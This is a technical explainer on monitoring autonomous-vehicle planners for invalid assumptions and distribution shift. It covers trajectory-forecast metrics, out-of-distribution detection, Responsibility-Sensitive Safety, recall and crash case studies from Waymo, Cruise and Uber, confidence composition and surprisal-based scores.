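# Detecting Invalid Assumptions and Distribution Shift in Autonomous Driving Planners

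## How a driving planner depends on forecasts, and what a monitor adds

In an autonomous vehicle, software does the driving, with or without a person ready to take over. It uses data from cameras, radar and, in many designs, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to control steering, throttle and braking many times a second. Much of the work is predicting what other people will do, because whether a path is safe depends on where they will be over the next few seconds, and the vehicle has to commit to its path before they get there.

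Engineers have traditionally divided the driving task among four components. Perception detects objects around the vehicle and measures their positions and speeds. The predictor, now usually a neural network, forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. The planner uses those forecasts to choose the vehicle's path, and control steers, accelerates and brakes to follow it. Every choice of path depends on assumptions about road users or the environment that must be true for the choice to be as safe as it appeared. A monitor is software that runs beside the planner and raises an alarm when an assumption appears false.

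### A left turn across traffic

Suppose the vehicle is waiting to turn left across an oncoming lane, at a junction where no signal stops the oncoming traffic. (The numbers are invented.) Perception detects a car 75 metres from the point where the two paths cross, approaching at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The predictor forecasts that this car will hold its speed and reach the crossing point in 5.0 seconds. The turning vehicle needs 3.5 seconds to clear the lane, which leaves a margin of 1.5 seconds. The planner requires a margin of 1.0 second, so it selects the turn, and control applies the throttle.

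*Design Space of Behaviour Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Ilievski, Sedwards and colleagues, 2019) divides planning into three layers. A mission planner picks the roads, a behaviour planner picks the manoeuvre, and a local planner draws a smooth path that the vehicle can physically follow. In the left turn, the forecast mainly affects the behaviour planner, because it determines whether the vehicle goes or waits.

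If the oncoming driver instead speeds up at 2 metres per second squared, perhaps to catch a green light, the car arrives after about 4.0 seconds and the margin shrinks to half a second. The planner had the right position and speed for the car, but its assumption about acceleration failed. The margin stays above one second only if the car accelerates by no more than about 0.7 metres per second squared. Probably no programmer wrote that limit down, because it follows from the forecast, the geometry and the required margin.

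### Making and scoring a forecast

A predictor is trained on recordings of real traffic. An algorithm adjusts the predictor's network until its forecasts are close, on average, to what the recorded road users did next, so rare behaviour has little influence on training. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, list aggressive merges, emergency vehicles and unusual road layouts as scenes that even large datasets underrepresent, and warn that predictors tend to make confident but wrong forecasts in such scenes.

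Many predictors produce several possible futures with a probability for each. For the oncoming car, the output might be 85% that it holds its speed, 12% that it brakes and 3% that it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. Designers choose how the planner handles the 3% case. It can plan only for the most likely future, weigh all three by probability, or require the turn to be safe in all three, which will make it wait a long time at busy junctions.

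Researchers usually score forecasts by distance. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between forecast and actual positions over the forecast horizon, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t-y_t\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\lVert \hat{y}_T-y_T\rVert$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast position at step $t$, $y_t$ is the actual position and $T$ is the number of steps. In the left turn, the hold-speed forecast puts the car 15, 30 and 45 metres along the road after one, two and three seconds, but the car accelerates and covers 16, 34 and 54 metres. The errors are 1, 4 and 9 metres, so the ADE is about 4.7 metres and the FDE is 9 metres.

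When a model forecasts several futures, a common benchmark score counts only the closest of *k* forecasts, as the survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains. In the example, one of the three futures matches the accelerating car exactly, so the best-of-three error is zero, even though a planner that acted on the 85% future got the situation badly wrong. Another survey, *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), warns that these scores become deceptively low as *k* grows, because a model that produces enough paths will get one near the truth. No one on the road can know in advance which forecast will be closest, and *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) takes account of this by averaging the error over 20 forecasts. A good best-of-*k* score is therefore weak evidence that the forecast a planner acts on is accurate.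 The main alternative is to score the probability that the forecast gave to the path the road user took, and measures of surprise start from this probability.

### Where the forecast sits in vehicles on the road today

All of this assumes that there is a forecast to inspect. Ilievski and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. An external predictor passes its forecasts to the planner through a clear interface. An internal predictor is part of the planner and updates its estimate of each road user's intentions with every observation. With an implicit predictor, the system learns how others behave while learning to drive, and no component outputs an explicit forecast. Ilievski and colleagues consider implicit prediction simpler and faster to run, but harder for people to interpret and verify.

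An end-to-end planner, which learns the whole mapping from sensor data to a path, may or may not belong to the implicit group. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many current end-to-end systems keep structured intermediate outputs, and differ from modular systems in that training tunes every part to improve the final driving. The newest variety is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes in camera images and text and outputs a path, sometimes with a written explanation.

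The vehicles in service in late 2026 use a mix of designs. Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet and has the most driverless experience, trains its system end to end. But according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the system keeps explicit representations of objects and a component that both predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the vehicle's path. Conference slides from Waymo also list "agent predictions" as an output alongside driving actions, so a monitor could read those predictions.

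Tesla replaced its modular code with an end-to-end network, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, but the article suggests that Tesla and its British rival Wayve may be understating how modular their systems still are. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September, while its customers' cars still needed a supervising driver.

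The Chinese carmaker XPENG began the full rollout of its second-generation VLA on 22 September, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026). This version has a world model that forecasts the next six seconds, including what surrounding road users may do, as the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *小鹏汽车第二代VLA大模型已实现L2至L4能力贯通* (2026). So a VLA can contain an explicit forecast too, but its chosen path may not depend on that forecast, and the designers of a monitor need to know whether it does.

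A VLA's written explanation is a poor substitute for a forecast. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) ran Alpamayo 1.5, an open VLA from the chipmaker NVIDIA, in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They collected 150 pairs of explanation and path, and judged each explanation by hand. A third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they cited something the cameras didn't show, such as a lead vehicle that was really in the next lane. Among the 100 reliable ones, 26 came with a path that didn't match the stated manoeuvre. Yu and colleagues picked the scenes for variety, so these rates describe their benchmark and not everyday driving. A monitor could still use the text as an input, because 27% of the mismatched paths were unsafe, against 3% of the matched ones.

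Developers can also attach a separate predictor to an end-to-end planner and check the planned path against the predictor's forecasts. But a monitor of those forecasts tests the predictor's assumptions about what will happen, which may differ from the planner's.

### Why testing before release leaves a gap

A situation is in-distribution when it comes from the process that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution when it does not. A distribution shift is a difference between that process and the one producing the situations the vehicle now encounters. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the common "closed-world assumption" that training, testing and operation all draw on one distribution. If the assumption held, good test results would carry over to the road.

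Developers limit the damage by defining an operational design domain, the roads, weather and other conditions for which they claim the vehicle is safe. This domain doesn't coincide with the training distribution, as Hodge and colleagues show with traffic signs. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the domain, while a rare European sign lies inside it but may appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a sign because of how its developers configured the training. Checking that the car is on an approved road in approved weather catches only the Chinese sign.

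More testing narrows the gap slowly. If a kind of situation turns up once in 200 million miles on average, and encounters are independent, a fleet that has driven 200 million miles, roughly Waymo's total in August 2026, still has a 37% chance of never having met it. With a thousand such kinds, about 370 would remain unseen, and the fleet would run into one of those about every 540,000 miles. The thousand is invented, but rare situations are common in aggregate whenever there are enough kinds of them.

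Simulation helps because developers can generate rare events at will. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents simulation as the answer to the problem that developers cannot find every edge case on the road. Waymo acknowledges in the same post that driverless operation reveals novel situations that simulations and human supervisors "might unconsciously smooth over". Simulation may miss such situations because Waymo builds its driving software, simulator and automated evaluator from one underlying model, which the company considers a strength. A behaviour that this model has never learned may well be missing from both the vehicle's forecasts and the simulated traffic used to test them.

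### The parts of a monitor

A monitor has an input, a score, a threshold and a fallback. Guo and Su's design illustrates the first three. Its input is the stream of prediction errors, which are the differences between where the predictor forecast a road user would go and where the vehicle observed it go. The score adds up evidence that the errors have changed, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses the threshold. Such a monitor needs very little computing time and no access to the predictor's internals. It depends on perception for the observed positions, so a tracking fault can look like unusual driving.

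The fallback is what the vehicle does after the alarm, such as slowing, widening its margins, stopping or asking for help. In the left turn, which of these helps depends on timing. One second after the vehicle sets off, the oncoming car is 1 metre ahead of its forecast position, which could be measurement noise. After two seconds it is 4 metres ahead, but by then the turning vehicle may be in the lane it has to clear, where stopping would be about the worst response. A monitor that detects errors only from outcomes will often be too late for the current decision, but it can still help with the next one if the alarm makes the planner require a wider gap.

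Waymo's vehicles also carry an onboard validation layer, which checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. The monitors discussed here instead check the assumptions behind a plan. Neither of Waymo's two posts describes a check of earlier forecasts against what then happened.

### Hits, false alarms and delay

To evaluate a monitor, researchers run it on scenes they already know to be shifted or ordinary. An alarm on a shifted scene is a hit, and one on an ordinary scene is a false alarm. The counts below are invented to illustrate one monitor at three thresholds, tested on 100 shifted scenes and 1,000 ordinary ones.

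| Threshold on the score | Hits (of 100 shifted) | False alarms (of 1,000 ordinary) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 200 | 95% | 20% |
| Medium | 80 | 50 | 80% | 5% |
| High | 50 | 10 | 50% | 1% |

Raising the threshold lowers both the false-alarm rate and the hit rate. Because the choice of threshold is partly a matter of preference, papers often report AUROC, which doesn't depend on it. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots hit rate against false-alarm rate, and it equals the probability that the monitor scores a random shifted case above a random ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Connecting the three points in the table with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.94.

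The false-alarm rate at 95% detection instead fixes the hit rate and measures the resulting rate of false alarms, which here is 20%. The same monitor looks excellent by the first measure and hard to use in practice by the second. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers write their requirements in the second form, as a false-alarm rate at a stated hit rate, so that they have a definite target.

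Neither number measures detection delay, the time from the change to the alarm. In *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), three versions of one statistical test needed 3, 5 and 8 observations to detect a change in the prediction errors. At ten observations a second, the slowest version takes half a second longer than the fastest, and a car at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres in that time.

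False alarms can also be measured in time. Guo and Su use the mean time to false alarm, which is the average wait for an alarm when nothing has changed. They define the false-alarm rate as its reciprocal, so it counts false alarms per unit of time rather than the share of scenes wrongly flagged. A monitor that computes ten independent scores a second and wrongly flags 5% of them raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. To average one an hour, it could wrongly flag only one score in 36,000.

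## The assumptions planners make and the ways they fail

In the left turn, the chosen path was safe as long as the oncoming car accelerated by no more than about 0.7 metres per second squared. Every assumption has this conditional form. If $A$ is the assumption and $\pi$ is the path the planner chose, the planner relies on

$$A \;\Rightarrow\; \pi \text{ is safe}$$

A plan can avoid a collision even when its assumption $A$ is false. If the oncoming car accelerates harder than assumed, for example, its driver may still brake in time. A monitor that tests $A$ will therefore raise some alarms about plans that would have worked, and more of them if the designers made $A$ stricter than the plan needed.

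Planners can't avoid making assumptions. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car on a busy highway, surrounded by other vehicles. The car can't ensure that none of them will hit it, and it could rule out such situations only by staying in the car park.

The table sorts assumptions by subject, with an invented example of each from the left turn.

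| Kind of assumption | Example in the left turn | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | The oncoming car can't accelerate by more than 4 m/s² | A measured acceleration of 6 m/s² |
| Rule-following | A car in the right-turn lane will turn right | It nears the corner without slowing |
| Fixed list of intentions | The driver will hold speed, brake or accelerate | The car begins a U-turn |
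| Near-rational choice | The driver won't steer into a vehicle in plain view | The car drifts over the centre line |
| Independence between road users | Each oncoming driver decides alone | A second car speeds up to follow the first |
| Road friction | The tyres grip well enough to clear the lane in 3.5 seconds | The wheels slip on setting off |
| Correct map | There is one oncoming lane | A car approaches in a second one |

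Many models of human behaviour are based on the assumption that people are nearly rational, meaning they usually pick actions that serve their goals and rarely make serious mistakes.

Some of these assumptions concern how the planner's own vehicle will move, rather than what other road users will do. If the turning vehicle must cover 15 metres from a standstill to clear the lane in 3.5 seconds, it has to accelerate at about 2.4 metres per second squared. On ice that allows only 1 metre per second squared, the same turn takes 5.5 seconds. The oncoming car arrives after 5.0 seconds, so the plan fails even if the forecast of that car is perfect.

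### Assumptions that engineers write down

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye built a planning rule around explicit assumptions, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It formalises five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and taking care where visibility is limited. RSS is meant to ensure that the vehicle never causes an accident, which is a weaker goal than never being in one.

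The rule for following another car shows how it works. The rear car has speed $v_r$ and the front car $v_f$. In the worst case, the front car brakes at $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The rear car takes a response time $\rho$ to react, accelerates at up to $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ in the meantime, and then brakes at no less than $a_{\text{min,brake}}$. The smallest safe gap is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's, or zero if that is negative:

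$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right\}$$

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which responds properly whenever the gap becomes too short will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car never reverses or brakes harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to repeat the proof for motion along the lane. It also derives monitors from the formal model to measure how well simulated driving agrees with the model.

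Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, and the rear car accelerates at up to 2 metres per second squared before braking at 4. If the designers assume that the front car brakes at no more than 5 metres per second squared, the safe gap is 25 metres. If they assume a limit of 10, the gap is 45 metres. Allowing for an instant stop increases it to 65 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic could not flow normally if cars had to allow for this. They want regulators to set these values, because a higher assumed braking limit is exceeded less often but makes the rear car drive more cautiously.

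Suppose the rear car follows at 30 metres, assuming that the front car will brake at no more than 5 m/s², but the front car brakes at 10 m/s². If the rear car brakes only at its planned 4 m/s², it hits the stationary front car at about 11 m/s. But a monitor can measure the front car's braking directly, and a single reliable measurement above 5 m/s² shows that the assumption is false. If the rear car then brakes at 8 m/s² from the end of its response time, it stops about 12 metres short. An alarm is useful within the same manoeuvre in this case because the rear car can measure the front car's braking at once and has braking in reserve.

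The engineering standard IEEE 2846-2022 lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in a set of common scenarios. Under the draft that IEEE (2022) presented that January, behaviour is "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. The draft bounds braking for a vehicle ahead, and speed, response time and how fast heading can change for a pedestrian crossing the road. It also includes road users who go against the signal at junctions, so developers cannot simply assume that everyone obeys traffic lights.

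The draft writes these bounds as symbols, and the numbers chosen for them greatly affect how a planner drives. IEEE's companion review of measurements found pedestrians averaging 1.5 metres per second at one kind of crossing, a maximum of 4.6 for jaywalkers in one source, and a running maximum of 12.4 in others. At those speeds, someone standing 4 metres from the vehicle's path would reach it in 2.7, 0.9 or 0.3 seconds. A planner that allowed for the highest speed would have to drive very slowly past every pavement with people on it.

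The standard also excludes prediction and perception errors and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system, according to IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the page of the working group that wrote it. The draft does mention a "trajectory monitoring system", but that system confirms that the planned path takes the assumptions into account. It would pass a plan that accounted for an assumed limit on how hard the car ahead brakes, even while that car was braking harder.

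A neural network has no explicit list of assumptions. If 3% of oncoming drivers in its training recordings sped up towards a turning vehicle, it will forecast about a 3% chance of that happening, though no engineer chose that number or can find it in the code. The network also learns regularities that nobody thought to question, such as that vehicles nearly always move in the direction they face. Developers can test for a regularity by changing the input and checking how the forecast changes, but only if they have thought of it. For the rest, a monitor has to rely on the inputs and the differences between forecasts and outcomes.

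### Four ways a forecast can fail

Let $x$ be what the vehicle observes, such as positions, speeds and the road layout, and let $y$ be what a road user does next. In real traffic, $P(x)$ is how often each situation occurs, and $P(y\mid x)$ is how often people take each action in that situation. The predictor estimates $P(y\mid x)$ with $q_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the network's adjustable parameters.

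**Shifted inputs.** The situations change but people's behaviour in each situation does not:

$$P_{\text{road}}(x)\neq P_{\text{train}}(x),\qquad P_{\text{road}}(y\mid x)=P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)$$

If a predictor's average error is 1 metre in dry weather and 3 metres in rain, moving it from a city where it rains 5% of the time to one where it rains 40% of the time raises its overall average error from 1.1 to 1.8 metres, even if drivers in both cities behave the same way in the same weather. If the training data contained no rain, its error in rain could be anything.

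**Shifted behaviour.** People act differently in situations that look the same:

$$P_{\text{road}}(y\mid x)\neq P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)$$

In the left turn, this would mean that 30% of oncoming drivers speed up instead of 3%, perhaps because the city has shortened its green lights, and the vehicle's inputs don't include signal timing.

**Misspecification.** No setting of the parameters reproduces the true behaviour. With $D$ as any measure of difference that is zero only when two distributions are identical,

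$$\min_{\theta} D\big(P(y\mid x),\,q_\theta(y\mid x)\big)>0$$

A predictor that can output only "hold speed", "brake" and "accelerate" cannot represent a U-turn, however many U-turns its developers add to the training data. A Bayesian learner with a fixed list of hypotheses has the same problem with any hypothesis not on the list. Every practical model is misspecified to some degree, so a missing behaviour matters only if including it would change the plan.

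**A rare event.** The model is right and the improbable thing happens:

$$q_\theta(y\mid x)=P(y\mid x)=0.03$$

The driver accelerates, as 3 in 100 do. Retraining would fix nothing, but the vehicle still has to get out of the way.

Misspecification and distribution shift can occur together. A predictor that extends every path in a straight line is misspecified everywhere, but on motorways the error hardly matters. Sending the car to a town full of roundabouts changes only $P(x)$, but it makes the misspecification dangerous.

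A single observation often cannot distinguish a shift in drivers' behaviour from a rare event. Suppose a planner assumes that 3% of oncoming drivers accelerate, and one does. This is ten times as probable if the rate has shifted to 30%. But if the developers had put the odds of such a shift at 1 to 1,000, the odds are now only 1 to 100, so a rare event is still much the better explanation. If three cars out of three accelerate, and the drivers decide independently, the odds become about even.

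A single observation can refute a model only if the model gave that outcome zero probability. The U-turn refutes the list of three intentions, and braking at 7 metres per second squared refutes a limit of 5, assuming perception measured it correctly. Most neural predictors give every outcome at least a little probability, so they are hard to refute this way. A single input can also look unlike anything in the training data before any outcome is known, but detecting a change in how often conditions occur, such as rainy nights becoming more common, takes more than one observation.

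### Assumptions that failed on the road

Recall reports and accident investigations describe what the software got wrong but rarely include its forecasts, and the manufacturers wrote the recall reports themselves. So identifying the false assumption often takes some inference.

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a Waymo vehicle hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, partly in the next lane. A second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup a few minutes later. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, attributes the fault to incorrect prediction of a towed vehicle that stays at an angle and does not track behind the vehicle towing it. Waymo (2024) describes the cause as a "persistent orientation mismatch".

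The false assumption was probably that a vehicle goes roughly where it points, or that a towed vehicle follows the one in front. The pickup violated both the whole time it was in view, so its measured positions should have differed from the forecasts repeatedly and in a consistent direction. This is an inference, because the filing doesn't say how long either vehicle tracked the pickup. The failure looks like a case of shifted inputs, though a predictor that could not represent sideways towing at all would also be misspecified. The first collision was a further signal, which a fleet-wide alert could in principle have passed on to the second vehicle.

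On 23 March 2023, a vehicle from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the vehicle first detected both sections of the bus, and then the rear section blocked its view of the front one. The software wrongly assumed that the hidden front section was still moving and that the rear would move with it, so the vehicle braked too late when the bus slowed.

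The bus's rear section was visibly slowing, which contradicted the forecast. If we assume an invented deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared while the forecast held the speed constant, the rear section would have been 0.75 metres behind its forecast position after one second and 3 metres behind after two. The city's buses had not changed. Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release ten weeks earlier, so this was closer to misspecification than to a shift in traffic, and a monitor that only checked whether the scene was unusual might well have missed it.

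On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* is the federal investigators' report on the crash. Fortune (2019), citing the investigation, reported that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its label for her. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the investigators' findings quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News. Smart Cities Dive reported that the software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

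For 4.4 seconds, the software tracked an object without settling on a stable classification. This is the clearest case of misspecification in the group because the software's possible intentions did not include crossing away from a crosswalk. Even without a correct label, a monitor could have counted the label changes as a warning, and the vehicle could have slowed. Uber told the investigators that its revised software would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. The person in the driver's seat, who was meant to take over if the software failed, was looking away from the road.

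The assumption that other drivers follow traffic rules failed in an unprotected left turn much like the running example. On 3 June 2022, a Cruise vehicle began turning as an oncoming car approached at about 40 mph in a right-turn and bus lane with a 25 mph limit. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the Cruise vehicle predicted that the car would turn right, into its path, and braked hard in the junction. The car went straight and hit the rear of the Cruise vehicle.

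The car's speed was evidence against the forecast that it would turn right. At 40 mph, a right turn with a 10 metre radius would need a sideways acceleration of about 32 metres per second squared, roughly four times what tyres can usually provide. To make the turn, the driver would have had to brake hard over the last 17 metres or so. The radius and the tyre limit are assumptions, and Cruise's report doesn't say whether the car slowed. Cruise counted one such incident in 123,560 driverless left turns, so the predictor may have given a sensible probability to a rare event, but one collision isn't enough to tell.

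Two Waymo recalls fit the pattern less well, because the plan was wrong even though the relevant facts were visible. Waymo's December 2025 filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), concerns vehicles that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. CBT News reported 19 illegal passings in Austin, including five in November and one on 1 December, after software updates. The fault dated from a release on 20 August, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. The NTSB is investigating another Austin incident, on 12 January 2026.

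The planner apparently acted as if it no longer had to wait. A monitor that compared forecast and actual positions would probably have missed the error, because the bus stayed still as forecast. Checking the rule directly against the visible lights could have caught it, as could counting violations across the fleet.

In May 2026 Waymo filed another recall (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) because its vehicles might slow but not stop on faster roads after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane. The implied assumption is that the water would be passable at a lower speed. The vehicles had already detected the flooding, so another alarm would have added little without a better response.

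San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 shows that traffic signal failures are not always independent. A power cut darkens signals across a district at once, so estimates based on isolated failures stop being useful, both for the planner and for any remote staff the vehicles call for help. Each vehicle can detect that the signal ahead is dark, but it needs information from other vehicles or the power company to tell a local fault from a citywide one.

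Monitors based on the written lists would probably have raised no alarm in most of these cases. A woman walking a bicycle, a slowing bus and a pickup being towed all stay well within any plausible limits on speed and acceleration. The assumptions that failed were about what kind of object was present, what a road user intended or how an object's parts moved together, and limits on motion don't cover any of these.

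### Combining several monitors into one confidence

A plan relies on many assumptions at once, and separate alarms for each don't measure how reliable the plan is as a whole. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to combine these alarms. The method applies to systems that engineers have formally verified, meaning they have proved by exhaustive calculation that every run is safe under stated assumptions.

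The engineers start by writing the condition for safety as a logical formula, such as "the road has enough grip and the car ahead brakes within its limit". They then build a monitor for each assumption that outputs the probability that it holds, and calibrate each monitor on recorded data, so that an assumption holds about 80% of the time when its monitor outputs 0.8. Finally they combine the outputs $M_1$ and $M_2$ according to the formula. If the assumptions are independent, the rules are

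$$M_{\text{both}}=M_1M_2,\qquad M_{\text{either}}=M_1+M_2-M_1M_2$$

If two assumptions have confidences of 0.95 and 0.90, a guarantee that needs both has a confidence of 0.855. If either one is enough, as with two redundant sensors, the confidence is 0.995.

The combined confidence is a good estimate of safety only under fairly demanding conditions. The verified model must account for most of the real system's safe behaviour, and breaking the assumptions must make failure likely. Otherwise the confidence can fall while the system remains safe. The monitors must also be calibrated, and the assumptions must be independent given the combined confidence. Each monitor's output must contain all the relevant information about its own assumption, and knowing the combined confidence must not make the individual outputs more variable.

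When all this holds, Ruchkin and colleagues can bound the error of the product. If the two monitors are never off by more than $e_1$ and $e_2$, the expected calibration error is at most

$$\max\left[\,4e_1e_2,\;\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(M_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(M_2)}+e_1+e_2+e_1e_2\right]$$

With errors of 0.05 and variances of 0.04, that comes to about 0.14. This figure covers only the assumptions, and the mismatch between them and actual safety adds to it.

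The guarantee is weaker against overconfidence, the error that matters most for a safety system. When both monitors have a maximum error of $e$, the bound allows the product to overstate the true probability by as much as $0.25+e$. Even with two perfectly calibrated monitors, the product could be 0.5 when the true probability is 0.25.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill and a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The product of the two monitors' outputs predicted safety with an AUROC of 0.78 for the car, against 0.70 and 0.67 for the monitors separately. For the underwater vehicle it reached 0.82, against 0.80 and 0.66. The largest overstatement of safety in any confidence band averaged about 0.18 in both tests. Combining the monitors helped, though only slightly for the underwater vehicle, and neither test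 involved traffic.

The error bounds also cover only two assumptions, and a driving planner makes many more. Ten independent assumptions, each with a confidence of 0.95, would have a combined confidence of 0.60, which might keep such a monitor close to its alarm threshold during ordinary driving.

Independence is the condition that driving is most likely to violate. Ruchkin and colleagues warn about assumptions that share a cause of failure, and the direction of the resulting error depends on the formula. Suppose two sensors fail only in heavy rain, which disables both and falls 10% of the time. The probability that at least one works is 0.90, the same as the probability that both work. The "either" formula, which assumes independence, gives 0.99 and so overstates the chance that at least one works. If the guarantee needs both sensors, multiplying their probabilities gives 0.81, which is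 too low but safer than an overestimate.

One remedy is to model the shared causes. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of which conditions influence which others, with a probability for each link. The network takes current measurements of conditions such as fog, rain and lighting, and outputs a safety estimate with its variance. The paper's example is the object detector of an automated valet parking system. On a public road, engineers would also need to know how each condition affects the behaviour of other drivers.

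## Surprise as a measure of how badly a forecast fits what happened

When a predictor outputs probabilities, a monitor can look up the probability it gave to what the road user then did. Surprise, or surprisal, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$s(y)=-\ln q(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is what the vehicle had observed when it made the forecast, $q$ is the forecast and $y$ is the outcome. Using the natural logarithm gives surprise in nats. An outcome with a forecast probability of 1 scores 0, one with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 scores 4.6. In the left turn, the oncoming car scores 0.16 if it holds its speed, 2.12 if it brakes and 3.51 if it accelerates.

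A forecast can have a large prediction error but low surprise, or a small error but high surprise. Suppose a car reaches a T-junction and the forecast gives left and right 50% each. Three seconds later the car will be 10 metres to one side or the other. If the planner uses the average of the two futures, the error is 10 metres whichever way the car turns. If it picks one at random, the error is 0 or 20 metres, which is still 10 on average. But the forecast gave the car's actual turn a 50% probability, so the surprise is only 0.69. Now suppose a forecast places a car in its lane with a sideways standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the car drifts by 50. The error is small in metres, but it is five standard deviations, so the surprise is high.

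### Allowing for how vague the forecast was

Raw surprise has no fixed scale. If a forecast spreads its probability evenly over 20 outcomes, every one of them scores 3.00, nearly as much as the accelerating car. The remedy is to subtract the forecast's entropy, which is the average surprise to expect if the forecast is right:

$$H(q)=-\sum_y q(y\mid x)\ln q(y\mid x)$$

| Forecast | Outcome | Surprise | Entropy | Difference |
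|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left 50%, right 50% | Turns left | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Hold speed 85%, brake 12%, accelerate 3% | Holds speed | 0.16 | 0.50 | −0.34 |
| The same | Accelerates | 3.51 | 0.50 | 3.01 |
| Twenty equally likely outcomes | Any of them | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |

If the forecasts are right, the difference between the surprise and the forecast's entropy averages zero over many observations. If 30% of oncoming drivers actually accelerate, 10% brake and 60% hold their speed, the average surprise rises to 1.36, or 0.86 above the entropy. A long-run average difference below zero is also evidence of a bad fit, because the forecasts are then more uncertain than the traffic justifies.

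### The normalised residual

Engineers used a similar correction long before neural predictors. A tracking filter, such as the Kalman filter, estimates an object's position and speed from noisy measurements. Before each measurement it forecasts a position $\hat y$, along with a covariance matrix $S$ that describes the combined uncertainty of the forecast and the measurement. The normalised squared residual is

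$$d^2=(y-\hat y)^{\mathsf T}S^{-1}(y-\hat y)$$

If the errors are Gaussian and $S$ is correct, $d^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per dimension. In two dimensions, the chance that $d^2$ exceeds a threshold $c$ is $e^{-c/2}$, so $d^2$ exceeds 5.99 for 5% of ordinary measurements and 9.21 for 1%.

Suppose the standard deviation is 1 metre along the road and 0.3 metres across it, and the errors in the two directions are uncorrelated. A car 1.5 metres ahead of its forecast position scores $1.5^2/1^2=2.25$, which is below the 5% threshold. A car 0.9 metres to the side scores $0.9^2/0.3^2=9$, which exceeds the threshold even though the error is smaller in metres. With ten independent measurements a second, the threshold would have to be about 21 to average one false alarm an hour.

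For a Gaussian forecast in two dimensions, surprise minus entropy equals $\tfrac12(d^2-2)$, so the residual already accounts for the forecast's spread. But the residual depends heavily on the assumed covariance $S$. If the true standard deviations are twice what the filter assumes, 47% of ordinary measurements exceed the 5% threshold.

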